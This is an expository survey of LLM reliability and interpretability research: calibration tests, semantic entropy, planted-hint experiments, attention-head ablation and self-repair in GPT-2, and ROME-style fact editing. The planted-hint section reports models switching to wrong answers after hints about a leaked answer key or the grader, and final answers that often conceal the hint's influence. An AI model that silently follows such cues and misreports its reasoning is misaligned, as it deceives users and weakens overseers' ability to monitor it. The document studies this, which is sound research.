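| Irrelevant administrative sentence added | Estimate hardly moves | Average shift 0.017 | Average shift 0.008 |
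| Evidence removed | Estimate gets worse | Error rises by 0.173 | Error rises by 0.200 |
| One piece of evidence replaced with a contradictory one | Estimate moves towards the new exact answer | 95.8% of runs | 100% of runs |

Dixon concludes that the estimates are "mostly" stable under harmless changes of presentation and that they respond to evidence. They were less stable when the order of the prompt changed. The evidence was the same in both orders, so the extra instability is hard to blame on a changed question and seems to come from the model. A correction fitted with the definitions first may not hold with the evidence first, so it needs to be checked again in that order.

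The samples are small. The paraphrase and order tests used 24 scenarios, each run twice, so 93.8% is 45 of 48 runs and 70.8% is 34. The contradiction test used 12 scenarios per model, and Dixon chose the replacement that would change the exact answer most. Passing it shows that the models respond to large changes in the evidence, but they might still miss small ones. Removing the prior probabilities of the states had no clear average effect, which is a little worrying, since the exact answer generally depends on them.

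A separate test used 200 records of financial-market commentary with hand-checked reference answers. Probabilities calculated from the model's phrases picked the right category 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities the same model wrote out when asked. The confidence figure a chatbot states is therefore not the best available measure of its uncertainty.

Both experiments used facts from outside the model, exact probabilities in one and checked answers in the other. But these facts were about what the evidence in the prompt supported, so if a market record had contained a false price, a well-calibrated model would have followed it.

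Repeating a prompt would have revealed very little of the error. Using another measure of distance, Dixon found that variation between repeats accounted for 1.8% of the squared error in one model and 0.7% in the other. The rest remained after averaging the five runs because each model made nearly the same errors each time.

### Sampling the same question many times

One of the best-known methods for detecting false answers relies on asking the same question repeatedly. A program usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) varied only this random choice and kept the question's wording and facts the same.

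They targeted confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model might name the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, on one run and the incorrect KRAS G12D on the next. If the answers vary like this, a user has reason to distrust all of them.

Counting different strings of words would exaggerate the scatter, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The researchers therefore sampled ten answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other, using another language model, GPT-3.5, to decide. They then computed the semantic entropy

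SE = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of group *i*. In the simplest version of the method, *pᵢ* is just the group's share of the answers.

Take Orvane, the invented furniture company whose head office moved from Lyon to Lille. Suppose that a model, asked ten times where the office is, answers Lyon seven times, Paris twice and Marseille once. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

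a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning would give 0.

Grouping the answers requires judgement. When a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method put these answers in different groups, though they differed only in precision, and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

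Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using then-current models such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The researchers used correct answers from outside the model only to evaluate the method, and someone who computes the entropy of a new answer has no correct answer to check it against.

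Later work has made the method more efficient but has also found it less dependable. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825. *BEACON* introduces that detector, so the comparison is not neutral, but it shows that the method's score of 0.79 does not hold on every benchmark.

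Dixon found a related problem with raw probabilities. Before correction, the entropy of the models' answer probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the exact answer, but after correction the correlation was 0.74. How widely a model spreads its probability over answers therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how uncertain the answer is given the evidence.

### Errors that repeat

If the model answers "Lyon" all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, even though the office is in Lille. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address errors a model has learned from false training data, or systematic failures of reasoning.

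Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. They tested four models on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing and often worse.

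The low scores follow largely from the definition. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so the method will rate it as at least as trustworthy as a correct answer. Tan and colleagues' more informative finding is that errors that varied were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If newer models follow the same pattern, resampling will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

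Asking the question in ten different wordings would expose a mistake that depends on the phrasing. But if the model learned "Lyon" from its training texts, it uses the same weights to answer all ten versions, and ten matching answers have a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. Unlike the electron microscope and the fluorescence microscope, the prompts rely on mostly the same process.

Long answers create the same problem within a single response, because the model's earlier sentences become part of its input. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones that directly follow it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A plausible reason is that once a biography gives the wrong university, samples of the next sentence will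 tend to name the same wrong professors.

### Planted hints

A model can also repeat an answer because of something irrelevant in the prompt. To test for this, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer and compare the result with a run without the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds on 12 models with published weights.

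The test had 498 multiple-choice questions, most of which every model could answer correctly without a hint. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and made all six hints point to it. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as the entry in an answer key, as the answer the automatic grader would mark correct, or as information from someone with unauthorised access to the key. The sixth added no text and moved the option to position A.

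A hint counted as influential only if adding it switched the model from a different answer to the chosen wrong option. The average rate per model ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The unauthorised-access hint changed 3,232 of 5,976 answers, or 54%, while the mention of an earlier conversation changed 11%. Moving the option to position A changed 186, or 3%, which suggests that few of the other changes were due to chance.

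Much of the debate about these experiments is about whether a model acknowledges using the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Young's own figure for that model was 75%, and Young's explanations for the difference are blunter hints, a looser criterion and possible updates to the model. In a rough keyword count over all 12 models, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore often not learn that the hint influenced it.

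*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written chain of reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This matters for whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. The evidence that the hint changed the answer is unaffected, because it comes from comparing runs with and without the hint rather than from the model's stated reasoning.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested the effect of adding right and wrong hints to medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted answer 99% to 100% of the time when it was right, and 80%, 74% and 85% of the time, respectively, when it was wrong. If Claude gives the hinted answer, the likelihood ratio in favour of that answer being right is therefore only 1.00/0.80 = 1.25. Someone who first gave the hint a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 56%.

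Following a hint is not always a defect. A professor's opinion is usually some evidence about a question in her field, and an answer key is very good evidence. A student who trusted a misprinted key would be mistaken but not unreasonable. The experiments show only that these statements changed answers the models would otherwise have given, many of them correct.

Planting a hint is much the same intervention as Dixon's contradiction test. In both, a researcher changes what the prompt states and checks whether the answer follows. Dixon counts a changed answer as a success because the new evidence changes the exact probabilities. In Young's test, an answer that follows the hint is wrong because the correct option is the same with or without the professor. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they knew the right answers independently of the model.

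The same applies to Orvane. If a user adds the sentence "Orvane has moved its head office to Lille" to the prompt, the model will probably change its answer from Lyon to Lille. If the sentence named Nantes instead, the model would probably answer Nantes. Either edit changes the information in the prompt without changing where the head office is.

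## Removing attention heads from GPT-2, and the heads that take over

Changing a prompt can show which words an answer depends on, but not which parts of the network produce it. To look for those parts, researchers keep the prompt fixed and remove components. In a widely used example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

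The researchers gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the verb, so the task is called indirect object identification. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored each sentence by subtracting the logit for the wrong name from the logit for the right one. The score averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

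GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%, since words such as "the" can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7%, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is the most probable next token.

### A circuit of 26 heads

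GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the logits using path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the substituted activation along chosen routes only. They found a circuit (a part of the network that performs a particular task) containing 26 of the 144 heads.

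The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce a similar signal with help from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would lower its loss when it is wrong.

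They also had evidence that did not involve removing heads. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers also calculated from the weights what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

With every head outside the circuit ablated, the score stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This does not show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller set of heads, without the negative name movers and some others, came within 0.1 of the full score. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found between the two scores was 3.09, so the full model must have had ways of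 doing the task that the circuit lacked.

### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other input.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit for "Mary", 0.7 because Mary is the name left over and 0.3 because the sentence calls for a name. These invented numbers give the following effects before any later component reacts.

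| Replacement for the head's output | Loss for "Mary" | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.0 | The push towards names in general disappears too |
| Average over sentences with many different names | about 0.7 | None |
| Average over sentences where "Mary" is always right | 0 | None, because nothing has been removed |
| Output on a sentence where "Peter" is right | 0.7 | "Peter" gains 0.7 |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They therefore replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. These averages kept the information that a name should come next, but lost the information that one name had occurred twice. Averaging over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would have kept the information about repetition too.

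Averaging activations can produce a state that never occurs in the model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a state they never enter. Resampling uses an output the head produced on another input, but this brings in information from that input, and results vary greatly depending on the replacement.

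The choice of what replaces a head's output can reverse the conclusion about what the head does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report a head in Pythia-160M that raised the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised that logit further, so a researcher who looked only at this result would have thought the head was lowering it.

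*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with an average as different doses of the same intervention, because they change the activation by different amounts. The 87% figure also depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and finds that such scores are highly sensitive to the method.

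### The name movers go and the answer stays

Wang and colleagues report that removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, even though these heads write the correct name into the output. When they repeated the path patching on the model without these heads, they found that other heads now made the correct name more likely. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the other four behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

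Self-repair is the general term for later components changing their contributions after a removal, so that the output changes less than expected. To measure it, researchers need a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score when nothing else changes. They can calculate this without removing the head, because the components' contributions add together. Rushing and Nanda define

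self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

In an invented example, a head contributes 2.0 to a score of 3.5. Without self-repair, removing it would leave 1.5. If the score is 3.0 after removal, it has changed by −0.5 while the direct effect has changed by −2.0, so the self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, meaning the rest of the network has made up three quarters of the loss. A researcher who knew only that the score fell from 3.5 to 3.0 would conclude that the head accounted for a seventh of the score, when it directly contributed more than half.

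McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this on a larger scale in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect would do alone. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it might also break later components. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss.

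Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models and tested the models mostly on ordinary text from their training data. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. The loss of the same head could be almost fully compensated on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

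A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues warn against that inference and suggest that the network may best withstand the removal of its more important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this when searching for circuits, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and will usually still rank highest even if the proportional error is large. This is reasonable for deciding which heads to study, but it does not help rule a head out.

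### Do other heads really take over?

The word "repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it, but part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the final vector by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If *r* is the size before the removal divided by the size after it, and no later component reacts, then

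change in logit = (*r* − 1) × (original logit) + *r* × (change in the head's direct effect).

If *r* = 1.02, the original logit is 15 and a head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the expected loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling also explains the misleading zero ablation in Pythia-160M, since replacing an output with zeros can shrink the vector a lot.

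Another part of the effect comes from components that had been offsetting the removed one. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit and that a later neuron, whose output depends on the head, subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues observed this in the late feed-forward layers of Chinchilla. These layers normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token, and they lowered it less after an ablation.

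Some heads contribute more after others are removed. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the direct contribution of backup head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed, while a randomly chosen head's stayed near zero. The paper also ranked heads by which names they attended to in the intact model, and this ranking separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.96. The ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ablation scores, so the two methods were not just measuring the same thing.

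The evidence is weaker for other backups. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared each head's effect with and without the name movers in place. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 without them, but three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect either way. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effect after the removal, so they could have included heads that were contributing all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that apparent repair reflects an opposition already present in the intact model. The growth in the effects of heads 10.2 and 10.6 is hard to reconcile with the idea that no head ever takes over, but the name "backup" is too strong for the group as a whole.

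It is also unclear why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favors networks that can do without any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the current vector holds a provisional answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. If an earlier head fails to supply the name, a later head can then correct the error. They also note that the heads that look for repeated patterns do not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this explanation.

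### Opposition and backup in other models

More recent experiments have found similar behaviour in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven families of open models without removing anything. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

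When a layer's contribution is removed, the next layer presumably has less to undo, so the effect of removing it will look smaller than the contribution was. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the results on Mary and John.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models. In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying opposed the answer less. By the tenth removal, almost all of the suppression was gone. The experiments removed contributions of different sizes from different models, so they cannot show which family repairs itself best.

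### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller connects these results to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other happens and would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and likewise without Billy's, so neither throw, taken individually, seems to have caused the break.

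Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is called preemption, and Mueller describes backup heads the same way. A backup head shows no effect until someone removes the head that acts before it, so a researcher who has found one head can remove it and look again. With overdetermination, removing either cause alone changes nothing, so there is no obvious place to start.

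Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. Researchers can still miss these components if they discard every component whose effect is below a threshold, because ten components that share a task may each have too small an effect to reach it.

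A chain of causes can mislead as well. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, one head may change a second head that changes the answer, yet removing the first head may leave the answer unchanged. Each connection in a circuit therefore needs its own test.

Mueller recommends patching in both directions, using more varied inputs and removing components in groups. Testing every group is infeasible because the circuit's 26 heads alone form about 67 million groups, and all 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³.

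### What the usual estimate leaves out

Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out what the two directions of patching measure. The usual method is to start from the clean run and give one head its corrupted activation. The resulting loss depends on the head and also on how its contribution combines with everything else in the clean run. Starting from the corrupted run and restoring only that head gives what they call its pure effect. The two are related by

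usual estimate = pure effect + interaction.

Suppose the score is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How the head combines with the rest of the network | Usual estimate | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Name mover 9.9 is close to the middle row. On 1,000 pairs of prompts, it had the largest pure effect of any head, 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281. The usual estimate is the sum of the two, 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are closer to the bottom row. Their pure effects are small because the corrupted sentences contain no repeated name for them to detect. Ranking by pure effect would drop all but one of them from the top 26, so neither number alone would have been enough to recover the circuit.

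Ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from ablating only the circuit's 26 heads. The other 118 heads account for the difference. Ablating them lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. These heads therefore helped the model with the circuit intact, but pushed its output towards the wrong name without it.

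Interaction matters less when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. On a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. On the sentences about Mary and John, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version, the correlation was 0.509. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. The rankings could also differ substantially in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

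Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small networks compiled from known programs, much as microscopists can check a microscope against a lettered grid. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found virtually no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. A method can therefore pass on the compiled networks and still misjudge a trained model.

They suggest measuring the interaction and using it as a warning, rather than subtracting it. If it is near zero, the head's effect does not depend much on the state of the rest of the network. If it is large, the estimate may not hold for other prompts, and ranking heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. This is sensible advice, and following it takes only four runs per head and pair of prompts. But measuring a single head's interaction does not identify which other heads are responsible, and they accept that finding out still requires removing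 heads in groups.

### A mechanism that gives the wrong name

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. Mary is still the right answer, but the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

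The successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than another ablation would have been, because it concerns sentences that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. It also shows that the circuit's heads have a large effect on the answer because they detect repetition, which always identifies the right name in the original templates. Measuring the size of the effect on those templates would not have revealed this.

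The templates also determined which name was correct, so the results did not depend on any facts about real people.

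## Tracing and rewriting a stored fact

Unlike the sentences about Mary and John, "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the name that completes it, so a model that answers "Seattle" must use something it learned in training and stored in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where in the network this happens. They then changed the weights there so that the model's outputs placed the Space Needle in Paris.

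### Finding where the answer comes back

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. The researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so that the network loses most of the information about what the sentence describes. They then restore one activation, at one layer and one token, to its value from the clean run. They repeat this for every layer and token and compute

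effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

The experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 prompts about facts that the model already completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27% in the clean run and about 8.5% with noise, a loss of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single activation had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the network computes its output from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the activation at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss.

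Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has learned about it. Attention in later layers would then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

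These are averages, and individual facts can differ. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

### Changing one matrix

Meng and colleagues treat the second of the two weight matrices in each feed-forward layer, *W*, as a memory of paired vectors. Given a key *k* that represents a subject, *W* outputs a value *v* containing what the model associates with that subject, so *Wk* ≈ *v*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they need a new matrix *W′* for which *W′k*\* = *v*\*, where *k*\* is the Space Needle's key and *v*\* is a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

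They get the key by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations. To get the value, they search for a vector that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

*W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*),

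where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. An edit takes about two seconds.

The formula also gives the side effects within the layer. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × *s*, with *s* = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

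For the Space Needle's key, *s* is 1 and the output becomes *v*\*. A subject with *s* = 0.3 gets three tenths of the same change, and one with *s* = 0 gets none. The edit is therefore most likely to affect other subjects if their keys resemble the Space Needle's.

To measure this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and prompts about similar subjects. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location, for instance, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and compared ROME with further training of a single layer.

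| | New answer more probable than the true one | Same, on reworded prompts | True answer still more probable for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

An edit passes the first two tests even if the new answer leads by a tiny margin. ROME's edits were weaker on reworded prompts, where the new answer led by an average of 62.7 points, compared with 97.9 on the original prompt.

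Some effects of an edit appeared only when the model wrote longer texts. After an edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model put Loch Lomond nearby, although the lake was not part of the edit. After another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

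Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the location found by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. This looks rather like Hacking's argument from two microscopes, since temporarily changing activations and permanently changing weights both identified the same region.

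### Edits that work in the wrong place

The agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and found many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

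Each edit's score was the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing results raised the figure to 94.8%.

This comparison is a little unfair to tracing because the edits almost always succeeded. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was almost no variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, and used three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

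Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one can override the others' contributions. An edit might instead open a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model. Either way, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before. Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time at the layer that stores a fact and 96% of the time elsewhere. One success at a layer then favours the hypothesis that the fact is stored there by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03.

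Hase and colleagues think tracing can show where activations carry a fact during a run, but not where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this distinction with two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked in layers where tracing found little. In both models, ablating feed-forward layers and a gradient-based method gave results close to those of tracing, so the mismatch in Dream was not specific to tracing.

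Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select seven neighbouring layers in each of six OLMo2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Tracing may give a reasonable first guess for a whole model, but trying edits at each layer shows directly where they work.

### The location depends on how one looks

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the prompts either with the original noise or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

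Part of the difference may come from what each method removes. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous buildings in European capitals, so swapping one for the other preserves that information. Noise can destroy this shared information as well, and layers that restore it will then appear important.

Noise can also disrupt the computation itself, as Zhang and Nanda found with the sentences about Mary and John. When they added noise to the repeated name, the name mover heads gave only 26% of their attention to the right name, less than half the usual share, and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered about half of the original performance, whereas it recovered all of it when they had swapped the names. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results with noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

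The number of layers restored and the measure used also affect the results. Restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. With noise, the subject's last token had 1.74 times the effect of its middle tokens on probability, but only 0.77 times their effect on the difference between logits. The special importance of the last token, one of the main findings of 2022, therefore depends partly on the measure.

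Meng and colleagues checked their results with several kinds of noise and found similar patterns. But if noise itself causes an error, all these checks could have that error, much as different chemical preparations all produced the mesosome.

The wording of the prompt can also change the location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's association with Paris to layer 12 for the prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", layer 16 for a prompt containing "is in the middle of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but it is hard to say that a fact is stored in one layer if that layer changes with the phrasing.

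One response is to judge components by more than their effect on the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) selects feed-forward layers by how ablating them affects the intermediate representations that the model uses to recall a fact. Researchers would still need to know where the fact is actually stored to say which method was right. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one method's output as the true location would be circular, because it would measure only whether two methods agree. It avoids this by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model trains on it. As with the lettered grid, a method could pass this test and still miss a fact that ordinary training had spread through the network.

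### Does the model accept the new fact?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether an edit changes more than a habitual completion. They used nine later methods that locate a place in the model and then edit it, and made 2,000 edits per dataset. In one example, they changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English and then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Because of the "not", the model should no longer answer "English".

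One of the nine methods was MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues developed to make many edits at once. On statements from CounterFact, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. In a separate test, a Qwen2.5 model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing a sentence. When asked whether the same statement was true or false, it was right only 37.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

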